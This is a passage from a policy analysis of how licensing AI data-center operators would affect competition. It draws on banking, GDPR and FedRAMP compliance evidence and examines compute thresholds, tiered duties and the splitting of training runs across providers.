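The neocloud could avoid the loss by applying before it buys. The chips stand idle only for the time by which the decision outlasts the preparations:

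idle time = time to get a decision − time from application to being ready to open

If the neocloud needs nine months to obtain the chips and prepare the building, a decision that takes six months leaves no chips idle, while one that takes 12 months leaves them idle for three months and costs $22.5 million. A predictable wait is therefore much less harmful than an uncertain one of the same average length. Even a hyperscaler with universal status under the Diffusion rule would have had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a data center in a new location, but it could have planned construction around that period.

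Applying early also reduces the damage from a refusal. If the neocloud bought the chips before a decision, faced a 10% chance of refusal, and would lose 30% of the purchase price by reselling them, its expected loss would be $9 million. The Diffusion rule let applicants for ordinary licenses submit purchase orders that were conditional on approval, which would remove this risk if the seller agreed. Nvidia might not agree while other buyers were willing to commit without conditions.

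An inspector can't approve a building before the operator finishes it, but lenders may want to see the license before they pay for the building. Operators could manage this conflict more easily if the regulator approved the company and its plans first, then inspected the site just before it opened. After the first approval, the company could borrow money and order chips, and only a late or failed inspection could leave the chips idle.

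### Procedural safeguards

A decision deadline would help most if it applied to every applicant. The Diffusion rule set its 30-day target only for complete applications for universal status. Officials could weaken any similar deadline by asking for more documents, so a license law should also limit the time they have to declare an application complete.

The law would have to specify what happens when officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval would protect the applicant, but it could let an insecure site open, and officials might refuse difficult applications to keep them from being approved by default. Sending late cases to a senior official who must decide within two weeks might be safer. That would give the agency a reason to finish on time without treating a missed deadline as proof that a site is secure.

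A provisional license could let an operator earn money during the review. The regulator could allow ordinary AI work but keep frontier training runs and the most valuable model weights off the site until it had finished its checks. At $1 an hour each, half the rent assumed in the earlier examples, 10,000 accelerators would bring in about $44 million in six months before electricity and other running costs. That would cover most of the $45 million loss. A provisional license would help less if a neocloud's only customer wanted the whole site for a frontier run.

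Published criteria would make it easier to apply early, because a company could design its building to meet them. The Diffusion rule's ban on extra conditions for universal status is a good model, but a license law should extend it to smaller operators. The law should also let a newcomer qualify with a credible plan and a later inspection. If several departments share the decision, a majority vote would keep one department from blocking a company that the others trust.

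Applicants also need written reasons for a refusal and a quick appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The neocloud in the example loses $7.5 million a month, so even a successful appeal would cost it $90 million if it took a year. A hyperscaler could keep its other sites running during the appeal. The law could let an operator that already has a license stay open while it appeals, unless officials found an immediate danger.

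The regulator could also publish how long each decision took, the applicant's size, and the result. This would cost very little and would show whether newcomers waited longer than hyperscalers.

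## What similar rules did to competition elsewhere

Governments already impose most of the duties that an operator license would include on other kinds of businesses. American banks must identify their customers, European websites are responsible for the companies they share data with, and cloud companies need security approval before they can sell to US agencies. Researchers have measured some of the effects of these rules on small and large firms.

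### Compliance costs at banks

Egan and Heim modeled their customer-identification scheme on banking rules, which have existed long enough to provide good data on their costs. Three sets of figures compare these costs at banks of different sizes.

In a 2020 study, the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated what 11 banks and credit unions spent on complying with anti-money-laundering rules in 2018. It counted staff time, software and outside contractors, but not overheads such as office space. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) covers all kinds of regulation and uses survey answers that state bank supervisors collected from 469 banks with no more than $10 billion in assets. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) uses ten years of the supervisors' surveys to compare the smallest quarter of responding banks with the largest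 quarter.

| Source | Cost measured | Smallest banks | Largest banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Anti-money-laundering costs as a share of operating expenses, 2018 | 2% | 0.6% |
| St. Louis Fed | All compliance costs as a share of operating expenses, 2014 | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Siems | Share of personnel expenses spent on compliance, 2015 to 2024 | 11.0% to 15.5% | 5.6% to 9.6% |

The first two rows are more consistent than they look. American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern* reports that community bankers in a more recent survey attributed 24.9% of their compliance costs to anti-money-laundering work. Applying that share to 8.7% and 2.9% gives about 2.2% and 0.7%, both close to GAO's figures.

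Small banks clearly pay proportionately more for compliance, but the gap is much narrower than it would be if compliance were mainly a fixed cost. The two largest banks GAO studied each had more than 1,000 times the assets of the two smallest, so a purely fixed cost would have been roughly 1,000 times lighter for them relative to their size. Their actual burden was about a third as heavy as the small banks' burden. The large banks also had riskier customers and needed more elaborate programs, so the gap might be wider if every bank had identical duties.

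The St. Louis Fed's dollar amounts allow a rough split between fixed and variable costs. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, and those with $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1.8 million. These averages fit a fixed cost of about $113,000 a year plus 2.7% of operating expenses. The fixed cost would be 6% of the smaller banks' expenses but less than 0.2% of the larger banks'. A straight line fits any two points, so the split is only illustrative, but it shows how quickly a fixed cost shrinks as a share of expenses when a company grows. An operator with 100,000 accelerators might have $1.75 billion in revenue, which would make it many times the size of even the larger banks. If its compliance costs resembled a bank's, they would hardly affect its ability to compete with Amazon.

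The 11 banks in GAO's study spent an average of $15 to check each new account, and the cost had no clear relation to a bank's size. One of the two largest had the highest cost, $44, while the two smallest spent $7 and $8. Checking a business account took more than an hour, about twice as long as a personal one, because staff often had to find out who owned the company. These figures are much closer to the Commerce Department's estimate of $39 per cloud customer than to the $500 to $4,500 that the hosting industry cited. But they exclude continued monitoring and extra checks on risky customers, and a foreign company renting thousands of accelerators would probably count as risky.

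GAO also recorded what it cost banks and credit unions to start checking who owned their business customers, which became compulsory in May 2018. A credit union that opened one business account that year spent less than $100. A very large bank that opened over 36,000 spent about $3.7 million, or roughly $100 per account. A small hosting company might have to spend more than the credit union, which only had to update an existing identification program.

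Monitoring costs were less predictable. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year and filed nine reports of suspicious activity. A smaller bank filed two, but each took about 80 hours, and its cost per report was nearly $18,000. One of the largest banks, with automated monitoring, spent about $500 per report. A neocloud with five customers would have far fewer alerts to review, but a single complicated case could occupy its whole compliance staff for weeks.

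The banks generally responded to these costs by offering fewer risky products and services rather than trying to recover the money from customers directly. Operators might respond to a license in the same way, by turning away foreign start-ups or academic collaborators whose identity is hard to confirm. A regional provider that specializes in such customers could lose more from turning them away than from the paperwork.

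All three sources have limits. GAO warns that its 11 banks aren't representative of the industry. Only about a tenth of American banks answered the surveys Siems used, and small banks have a reason to exaggerate their costs to regulators. Even his largest group consists of community banks, so it can't show how a medium-sized bank compares with JPMorgan Chase. The St. Louis Fed did rule out the possibility that large banks spend less because they comply less well, since supervisors' confidential ratings of bank management were no worse at the larger banks.

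Regulatory costs can also lead small banks to sell. Banking Exchange reports that 85% of bankers in a Federal Reserve study considered these costs important when they weighed offers to buy their bank. That figure reflects bankers' stated motives and doesn't measure how many banks sold because of regulation. Bankers' concern about regulation also changes with the political climate. CSBS's *Net Interest Margins Bump Reg Burden as Top Community Bank Concern* (2025) reports that regulatory burden fell to sixth place among community banks' external worries in 2025.

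### Did regulation stop new banks from opening?

A bank charter is more like an operator license than customer identification is. Every new bank needed a charter, yet an average of 185 opened each year between 1960 and 2006, so a licensing requirement evidently doesn't prevent entry by itself. From 2010 to 2024 the average was below seven, a decline many bankers blamed on the stricter rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

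However, *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) modeled decisions to open banks from 1976 to 2013 and estimated that at least 75% of the decline in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation. The Richmond Fed explains that near-zero interest rates had made new banks less profitable by narrowing the gap between the interest banks charge borrowers and the interest they pay depositors. Regulation did not necessarily cause the rest of the decline, and Adams and Gramlich say its separate effect is harder to quantify.

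The explanation that low interest rates had discouraged new banks implied that more would open once rates rose. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate above 5% in 2023, but only nine new banks opened that year.

In *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) looked for other causes in national data from 1960 to 2023. They found that economic growth, interest rates and regulation all mattered, but that technology had the largest effect. Online banking lets an established bank serve a distant town without opening a branch, so a new bank has less opportunity there. Large banks can also spread the cost of software over more customers.

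They used their model to estimate the effect of relaxing the rules under 2023 conditions. Substantially cutting both general regulation and the capital founders must raise would add 13 new banks a year according to their detailed results, but only five or six according to their conclusion. They don't explain the difference. Both numbers are far below the old average of 185.

The model is fairly crude. It uses only 64 yearly observations and measures regulation partly by counting pages in the Federal Register, which covers every industry. Its measure of technological change, investment in information technology, has grown for decades, so it could reflect the effect of another long-term trend. When the researchers added a measure of digital banking, the effect of general technology investment was no longer statistically significant.

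Recent events suggest that official attitudes make some difference, but they don't settle the dispute. The agency that charters national banks received 40 applications in 18 months, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months* (2026), and regulators say they want more. Reosti (2026), in *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens*, counted seven openings by mid-September. But Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, reports research finding that even a sharp cut in regulation wouldn't restore pre-crisis numbers.

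The separate effect of capital requirements may be the most useful finding for AI data centers. In the 2023 version of the model, lowering the capital needed to open a bank added seven banks a year, while reducing general regulation added four. A license that tested an operator's financial strength could similarly do more to keep out indebted neoclouds than one that only required reports. The banking history also suggests that a license would not be the only reason companies stay out of the market. Chips and electricity already make entry expensive, much as technology did in banking.

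### A sudden change in European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a sharper test because enforcement began on a known date, May 25, 2018. Websites use outside vendors to sell advertisements, count visitors and host videos. Under the GDPR, a website that shared visitors' personal data with these vendors risked fines of up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. Walden and Michels note that people had warned that the GDPR, like cloud security rules, would favor large companies.

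In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They connected through a service that made them appear to be in France. They calculated each vendor's market share from the number of sites that used it, then measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

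| Vendor market | Change in index after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Web hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |

A week after enforcement began, websites were using about 15% fewer vendors and were more likely to drop the small ones. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Concentration among vendors other than Google and Facebook fell by 6.2%.

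The first week's change is hard to attribute to anything other than the rule, because about three quarters of the drop in vendor use happened within two days of the deadline. Concentration also rose 19.3% among vendors that probably used personal data, compared with 5.6% among those that probably didn't.

By the end of 2018, concentration across all vendors had returned almost to its starting point, though advertising was still more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about these later figures because they had no comparable group of websites outside the law's reach. Vendor use had been growing before the GDPR, which could have hidden a lasting effect. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have brought vendors back once they saw that no one was being fined.

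Peukert and colleagues (2022) also found that concentration rose, using data collected as an American user would see it. Zhuo and colleagues (2021), however, found that the GDPR had no effect on how the internet's underlying networks connected to each other. Johnson and colleagues, who discuss both studies, explain that website vendors account for only a modest share of internet traffic. A rule can therefore change who sells services on the internet without noticeably changing the infrastructure underneath.

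The law could punish websites for their vendors' conduct, so they chose vendors based on trust rather than the vendors' compliance costs, and most kept the well-known ones. AI developers might do the same if they thought a large operator's license was safer. The well-known vendors weren't necessarily safer, since France's regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020.

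A similarly quick recovery is less likely with data centers. A website can add or remove a vendor in an afternoon, but a developer that has signed a five-year contract for a data center can't easily leave. A license might therefore take longer to affect market shares, and any shift toward the hyperscalers could last for years. Operators also couldn't relax their compliance as websites apparently did, because a regulator that refuses to let a data center open is enforcing the rule from the first day.

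The small change in hosting offers little reassurance about cloud companies, because the study uses "hosting" to mean delivering pieces of a web page. The leading product in that category was a set of Google tools for website developers. The GDPR also gave websites little reason to drop a vendor that handled no personal data.

### Why medium-sized firms may pay the most

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates that firms across the whole economy spent an average of 1.34% of their payroll on people doing compliance work. The estimate combines detailed records of the jobs at American workplaces from 2002 to 2014 with descriptions of the tasks each job involves.

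The share rose with size, peaked at workplaces with about 500 employees, and then fell. Small firms therefore had the lightest burden in some respects, the opposite of what the bank surveys found. A likely reason is that many rules exempt small firms, while the largest can spread their fixed costs widely. Mid-sized firms no longer qualify for the exemptions but have too few employees to spread the costs well.

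Many existing rules exempt small firms but put the full duties on medium-sized ones, and neoclouds such as CoreWeave could easily be treated the same way. A capacity threshold would exempt small hosting companies but put the full duties on CoreWeave, which had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, when Amazon had more than a million.

But payroll is a misleading measure of size for a company that spends most of its money on chips. Suppose a neocloud with $5 billion in revenue employs 1,500 people at an average cost of $200,000. If it spent 3% of its payroll on compliance, more than twice the average Trebbi and colleagues found, it would spend $9 million, or 0.18% of revenue. Their data also leave out spending on equipment, buildings and outside contractors, which would account for much of the cost of securing a data center. The study is good evidence that medium-sized firms can have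 the highest burden, but we can't tell from it how high that burden would be for a neocloud.

### Security approval for government cloud services

The federal FedRAMP program more closely resembles the security part of a license. A provider has to document its security controls, pay an independent assessor to test them, and keep reporting after approval. Companies without approval can still sell to everyone except federal agencies.

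Estimates of the cost range from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, according to the Government Accountability Office's 2024 review of the program. They vary partly because agencies and providers count different things. These amounts would matter greatly to a start-up with $5 million in revenue but very little to a neocloud with $5 billion. Approval has also often taken a year or more.

The need for a sponsor may have hurt newcomers more than the cost did. On the usual route, a provider had to find a federal agency that wanted its service and would take it through the process. Amazon and Microsoft had plenty of agencies to ask. A new company needed approval before it could serve a government customer, but it couldn't get approved without already having one lined up. An operator license could create the same problem if the regulator required a signed contract before reviewing a data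 center, because AI developers would want the operator to have a license before they signed.

Small companies appear on FedRAMP's list of approved services, but counting them is a poor way to judge FedRAMP's effect on competition. The list doesn't show how many small providers never applied. Many small software companies run their products on Amazon's or Microsoft's approved infrastructure and rely on the larger company's controls for part of their own approval, so a list full of them could mean more business for the hyperscalers. A neocloud that owns its chips doesn't run on another company's approved infrastructure, so it can't rely on that company's controls.

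In March 2025, FedRAMP announced an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks. The first 20x pilot let providers apply without a sponsor. FedRAMP approved more than twice as many services in fiscal year 2025 as in the year before, though many went through the older process as officials cleared a backlog. It planned to extend the new approach in 2026 from low-risk services to ones that handle more sensitive information.

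Researchers could use these reforms to measure whether faster approval helps small providers more than large ones, but no one appears to have done so yet. The reforms began with the services that are easiest to check. Software can confirm within seconds that a company has encrypted a database, but not that guards are watching a loading dock, so a license for frontier data centers would still depend on human inspectors.

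### Countries that already license cloud providers

Malaysia has required cloud providers to hold a class license under its communications law since January 2022. Companies get this license by registering, without a detailed review. It is a weak test of an operator license because a provider that can expect approval has little reason to delay buying chips.

China's license for data-center services is much more demanding, and foreign companies have generally been unable to hold it themselves. Amazon and Microsoft therefore offer their cloud services in China through local partners, including Sinnet for Amazon and 21Vianet for Microsoft. In 2024, the government began to allow fully foreign-owned data-center businesses in a few pilot areas.

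In China, the license has restrained two of the hyperscalers, but only because the government used it to favor domestic companies. Small Chinese providers did not necessarily benefit. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent became large cloud companies under the same system, though they might have done so without it.

No study appears to have measured the effect of either country's license on competition. In Malaysia, a researcher could compare the number and size of local providers before and after January 2022 with the trend in neighboring countries. But foreign companies were investing heavily in Malaysian data centers at the same time, which would have changed local providers' market share whether or not they had to register. China is even harder to study because the government has controlled entry into data-center services since the industry was young, leaving no period of open competition for comparison.

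## Whether lighter duties for smaller operators would work

Lawmakers could exempt small operators from licensing, or ask less of them, so that compliance does not push them out of the market. The simplest version would require a license only for operators above a single capacity threshold. A more gradual version might ask small operators only to register, medium-sized ones to check their customers, and the largest to accept full inspections. Either way, lawmakers have to choose what to measure and where to set the thresholds.

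### Converting the threshold into chips and megawatts

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set the best-known threshold. Companies had to report any computing cluster with both a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and, as Heim and colleagues note, networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition excluded facilities whose chips could not easily work together on one model.

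An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold works out as:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, such a cluster would draw about 140 megawatts.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and the order did not specify what length to use. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths and for Nvidia's GB300, which operators were installing in 2026. It assumes 2 kilowatts per GB300.

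| Chip and number length | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Chips needed to reach 10^20 | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 101,000 | 140 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 51,000 | 70 MW |
| GB300, 16-bit | 2,500 | 40,000 | 80 MW |
| GB300, 8-bit | 5,000 | 20,000 | 40 MW |
| GB300, 4-bit | 15,000 | 6,700 | 13 MW |

The last row is an extreme case, because developers use 4-bit numbers more for running finished models than for training. But a license law that didn't specify the number length could apply to operators of very different sizes, depending on whose interpretation prevailed. Even with 16-bit numbers throughout, the cost of the chips in a threshold-sized cluster has fallen from $3 billion for H100s to about $2 billion for GB300s, assuming $50,000 per GB300.

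A cluster well below 10^20 operations per second can train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. Using the peak speed in the table, the number of H100s is closer to 38,000. They acknowledge that the order's threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

### Thresholds that governments use for other purposes

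Governments have usually set data-center thresholds in megawatts, and most are well below 80 megawatts. The last column below shows the equivalent number of GB300s, at 2 kilowatts each. The conversion is rough because some rules count only the power for computing equipment and others count the whole site.

| Rule | Threshold | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
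| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW | Energy reporting | In force | 250 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 MW, or 10 MW for a company's own use | Security and resilience | Still before Parliament | 500 or 5,000 |
| Singapore data-center license | 3 MW | Energy efficiency | Parliament passed it in October | 1,500 |
| Singapore foundational infrastructure license | 10 MW, or S$100 million in revenue for cloud companies | Security and resilience | Parliament passed it in October | 5,000 |
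| U.S. AI Environmental Impacts Act | More than 50 MW | Environmental reporting | In House committees since June | 25,000 |
| U.S. Ratepayer Protection Act | More than 100 MW | Paying for grid upgrades | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | 50,000 |

The British thresholds come from the UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper on the bill. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Lords will consider the latest amendments on December 7. The American figures come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

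Singapore's law is the closest of these to an operator license because large data centers will need permission to run. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers cross the higher thresholds (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). Some members of parliament asked whether the law would drive investment to neighboring countries. The government has not yet written the detailed duties, so it is too early to look for an effect on competition.

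Low thresholds suit these laws because even a small data center can matter to the people who rely on it. The UK government cites two data centers that failed in a 2022 heatwave and took down most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) says in *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* that the country chose its higher thresholds to cover companies whose failure would significantly affect the economy and society.

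With 2026 chips, a license aimed at frontier training runs of 10^26 operations would probably need a threshold somewhere between 10 and 50 megawatts. At 34% utilization, a 1-megawatt site with 500 GB300s would take over seven years to perform that many operations. A 10-megawatt site would take nine months, and a 50-megawatt site less than two months. Egan and Heim cite an estimate from 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, but only a minority of them held AI chips.

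The British bill's treatment of data centers that serve only their owners would be a bad model for an AI license. These can be ten times larger than commercial ones before the duties begin. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect customers, but an AI developer training in its own building poses much the same risk as one that rents. If a license copied the tenfold difference, Meta could build a much larger unlicensed cluster for its own models than CoreWeave could build for a customer.

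### The neoclouds in the middle

A threshold per building and a threshold per company would give very different results. CoreWeave had about 850 megawatts of active capacity and has leased 49 data centers, which is about 17 megawatts per data center if the capacity is spread evenly. Many of its buildings could therefore fall below a 50-megawatt threshold, although the whole company has nearly 8 × 10^20 operations per second of computing capacity. The U.S. environmental bill partly deals with this by counting any "connected group" of facilities together.

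Suppose a license applied to every company with a total capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second. A university with 4,000 GB300s would have a tenth of that and a regional provider with 10,000 would have a quarter, so neither would need a license, but CoreWeave would. Lawmakers could exempt CoreWeave by raising the threshold to 10^21, which would still cover Google, since it has about five times that much. But CoreWeave could then use a tenth of its chips to perform a run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks without a license. Any threshold high enough to exempt CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, would also exempt operators that can host frontier training, which defeats the purpose of the license.

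Tiers would therefore mostly protect universities and regional providers, which have little chance of winning OpenAI's or Anthropic's largest training runs from a hyperscaler. Sparing them is still worthwhile, because they would otherwise pay for duties that have little to do with their work, and some may grow into serious competitors. CoreWeave, which began by mining cryptocurrency, would have been far below any of these thresholds in its early years. But an exemption that ends when a company starts to compete at the frontier would do little to prevent entrenchment there.

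Defining "small" by the number of employees would cause a different problem, because a company with few employees could run a lot of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that about 99% of American telecommunications resellers had fewer than 500 employees, and took this as a sign that nearly all of them were small businesses. By that measure, a neocloud could run 100,000 accelerators with fewer than 500 employees and still count as small.

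A middle tier could help neoclouds if it reduced their paperwork without lowering the security standard. A thief who wants a model's weights will look for the operator that protects them worst, so it would be hard to justify weaker security at CoreWeave than at Microsoft for the same model. A regulator could instead require fewer reports from neoclouds, give them longer to comply after they cross the threshold, and set firm deadlines for its own decisions.

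Singapore's revenue test delays the duties for growing companies because it uses a three-year average. If a cloud company's annual revenue there rose from S$25 million to S$50 million, S$100 million and then S$200 million, its average would be S$58 million in the third year. It would cross the S$100 million threshold in the fourth year, when it could better afford the duties. The 10-megawatt test for data centers doesn't use a multi-year average.

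Duties could also depend on what an operator hosts. A neocloud of any size that only ran small, already trained models would face lighter rules than one that trained frontier models. This would help some neoclouds, but those competing with the hyperscalers to host frontier training would still have the full set of duties.

### Splitting work among small operators

An exemption for small operators gives customers a reason to use several of them. The bureau refused to exempt small firms from its 2024 customer-identification rule, arguing that letting even small firms provide "unregulated access" to cloud services could allow malicious actors to attack the entire network.

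The argument against exempting small operators is stronger for hacking than for frontier training. A hacker may need only one rented server, which even the smallest host can provide. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, more than any small host has. For frontier training, exempting one small operator is therefore fairly safe, but a group of them might together supply enough chips for a run.

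A developer can split a run over time as well as between places. It could rent 20,000 H100s from each of three providers in turn, for 50 days each, and move the partly trained model from one to the next. At 40% utilization, each provider would count about 3.4 × 10^25 operations. The total would pass 10^26, but no provider would have seen more than about a third of the run.

Bank reporting rules have the same problem. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers broke their deposits into smaller amounts, which is called structuring. Egan and Heim point out that structuring is now a crime, and a license law could also ban splitting a training run to avoid a report. They also say that banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, which suggests that such a ban would need visible enforcement.

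Heim and colleagues think that splitting a training run among providers to stay below the threshold would be difficult. They suggest setting the threshold slightly above the size of today's largest runs. A much better model usually needs about ten times as much computation, so its developer would have to find more than ten providers to keep each one's part below the threshold. Few providers have that much capacity, and dividing a run among them would slow it down.

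This reasoning works for a threshold on how much computation each customer uses, but much less well for an exemption based on the operator's size. Finishing 10^27 operations in 90 days at 34% utilization requires a peak speed of about 3.8 × 10^20 operations per second. If operators below 10^20 were exempt, a developer could split the run among four of them just under the limit. With a limit of 10^19, the developer would need 38, which is far less practical. A run of 10^26 operations would fit within a single operator exempt under the 10^20 limit. A high capacity threshold is safe only if unlicensed operators still have some duty to watch for very large customers.

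#### Counting each customer's use

Egan and Heim propose that providers add up each customer's use and issue warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a customer using 20,000 H100s at 40% utilization would trigger the warnings after 73 and 117 days and reach the threshold after 146, leaving the provider plenty of time for a full identity check. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than a frontier developer or far more than the threshold.

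A customer's total computation can be a misleading sign of whether it is training a frontier model. Because of experiments and failed attempts, a developer may use two to four times as much computation as its final training run needs, so some customers would reach the threshold without training a frontier model. The customer who moved from provider to provider every 50 days would never trigger even the 50% warning. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track the rate of use as well as the total. A provider can see in the first week that a customer renting 20,000 H100s is using computation fast enough to reach 10^26 within five months.

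#### Sharing information without helping a cartel

Providers could catch more splitting by comparing their customers' use, but competitors that exchange customer lists could also use them to divide the market or fix prices. Egan and Heim note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have issued guidance allowing companies to share information about cybersecurity threats. They want similar guidance for compute, or a law that protects such sharing. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without showing each other the rest of their lists.

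Small operators would have good reason to worry about an exchange that included Amazon. If a neocloud had one important customer, a competitor could use even a match on that customer's name to try to win the customer away. Operators could avoid this by sending their totals to the regulator, which would add them up and contact only the providers involved in a suspicious case. The regulator would then hold a sensitive record of who was training what, so it would need strong security.

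#### A basic duty for everyone

Exemptions for smaller operators don't work well if the exempt operators keep no records. Egan and Heim suggest a light identity check for all cloud customers and a thorough one for frontier developers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition opposed universal checks, citing a 2023 report in which a presidential advisory committee found that identifying foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse by hackers. If the committee is right, small hosts would pay for checks that bring little benefit.

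The basic duty could be much narrower. For example, every operator might have to identify and report any customer that used more than 10^24 operations in a year. That is about 1,000 H100s running for a month at 40% utilization, which would cost around $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Most small hosts would rarely have such a customer, and a company that spends this much should be easy to identify. A developer trying to hide a run of 10^26 operations would have to split it among at least 100 operators or 100 convincing shell companies. Operators would still have to check who owned their largest customers, because otherwise one developer could open several accounts under different names.

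### Thresholds that age and companies that stop growing

A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second needs 60% fewer chips with GB300s than with H100s, so a fixed threshold in operations per second now applies to smaller companies. A fixed threshold in megawatts has the opposite problem, because it lets more compute go unlicensed as chips become more efficient. A 50-megawatt site could hold about 36,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second. The same site filled with GB300s would reach 6.3 × 10^19, nearly 80% more.

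Lawmakers could instead require a license from any operator with more than a fixed share of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, half a percent of the total was about 100,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the 2023 order's threshold. If the world total doubled, the threshold would double too, so an operator that started below it and grew only as fast as the market would never cross it. This would be good for competition but worse for safety, because a cluster that could train a dangerous model this year could still do so next year, even if everyone else's clusters had grown.

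No formula can settle this conflict, so somebody will have to review the threshold regularly. The British bill will let the government adjust its thresholds as technology, markets and risks change. But each review gives the hyperscalers another chance to lobby. Companies also need to know about any change well in advance, since a neocloud may sign a lease years before it installs its last chip.

Some companies might stop growing just below the threshold. French companies, for instance, have clustered just under 50 employees, the size at which many labor-law duties begin. Suppose a license has fixed costs of $53 million a year, the amount that would put a mid-sized neocloud one percentage point behind a hyperscaler. If each accelerator brings in $17,500 a year and a tenth of that is profit, an operator at the threshold would have to add about 30,000 accelerators to cover that cost. That is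 less than a year's growth for a successful neocloud, but a regional provider with slower growth might prefer to stay below the threshold.

An operator could also split into two companies that each fall below the threshold. The law would have to treat companies under common ownership as one operator, and it should count rented chips as well as owned ones. Otherwise a hyperscaler could lease clusters from several unlicensed operators and control far more unlicensed compute than any of them.

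Operators would have less incentive to stop growing at a particular size if their duties increased in small steps. An operator might first report its largest customers, then adopt a full identification program, and face yearly inspections only when it was several times larger. More steps would give companies more thresholds to avoid, but crossing each one would cost less.

### Making compliance easier at any size

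Some kinds of relief don't depend on a threshold, so they could help neoclouds too. The regulator could publish a model compliance program and promise not to penalize operators that followed it properly, a promise known as a safe harbor. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for safe harbors in the 2024 rule because small companies could not tell how much checking was enough. A neocloud could copy the model program instead of paying consultants to design one. The main risk is that the regulator would base the program on what the hyperscalers already do.

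Heim and colleagues worry that extra rules could concentrate power among the hyperscalers, and they want smaller providers to have access to the technical tools for verification. They suggest that the National Institute of Standards and Technology help develop standards and open-source tools.

The coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's word about whether it was training a model that the rule covered. This would cost little, but a developer with something to hide would lie. Heim and colleagues propose that providers compare these statements with how the customer actually used the chips. Software trained on records of more than 3,000 AI jobs has identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten kinds of model a job involved, though real customers would be more varied and some would try to disguise their work. A safe harbor could protect an operator that accepted a customer's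 statement unless the operator's usage records clearly contradicted it.

Operators could also share a verification service, which would check each developer once and issue a certificate that every operator accepted. This would not save much money on frontier customers. If 10 operators each checked the same 50 developers at $4,500 a check, the highest price in the banking survey, they would spend $2.25 million in total, while a shared service would spend $225,000. The bigger benefit would be speed, because a new neocloud could accept a certified developer at once, with as much confidence as Amazon. The service should be independent of the hyperscalers, because it would learn which developers were looking for new suppliers.

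License fees are easier to adjust. Under the British bill, regulators could recover their costs from the companies they oversee but could not make a profit, according to techUK, a technology trade association. Regulators would have to consult companies before setting the charges. Suppose an AI regulator had a budget of $20 million and three licensees, with 5 million, 800,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $6.7 million. If they paid by capacity, the smallest would owe about $340,000, or 0.02% of its revenue at $2 an hour per chip. Even an equal share would be only 0.4% of its revenue, so scaling the fee would help less than shortening the wait for approval.

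The 2024 proposal would also have let a reseller use its supplier's customer-identification program if the supplier agreed. This would save the reseller most of the work of designing its own, but it could make a company that rents chips from Amazon, for example, more dependent on Amazon. If the reseller moved to a cheaper supplier, it might have to replace its compliance program. Amazon could also charge for the program or demand the names of customers it would like to serve directly. The regulator could prevent most of this by approving the program separately from the supply contract and letting resellers keep their copy when they switched suppliers. Resellers could then report to the regulator without giving Amazon their customer lists.

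Neoclouds would gain less from relying on another company's compliance program because they own their chips and have no cloud supplier whose program they could use. In many of their deals, a hyperscaler is the customer. When Microsoft rents a neocloud's cluster and resells the capacity, it already checks the final users, so the regulator could let the neocloud rely on those checks. But the neocloud would need its own program before it could rent the same chips directly to a developer. Putting off that expense would make it harder for the neocloud to stop depending on Microsoft.

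## Whether public compute could offset the effect

If a license made private compute scarcer or more expensive, governments could supply some themselves. They could buy accelerators, or rent them from private operators, and give the computing time to universities and smaller firms. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have put duties on operators of computing clusters, and it also planned a public cluster called CalCompute.

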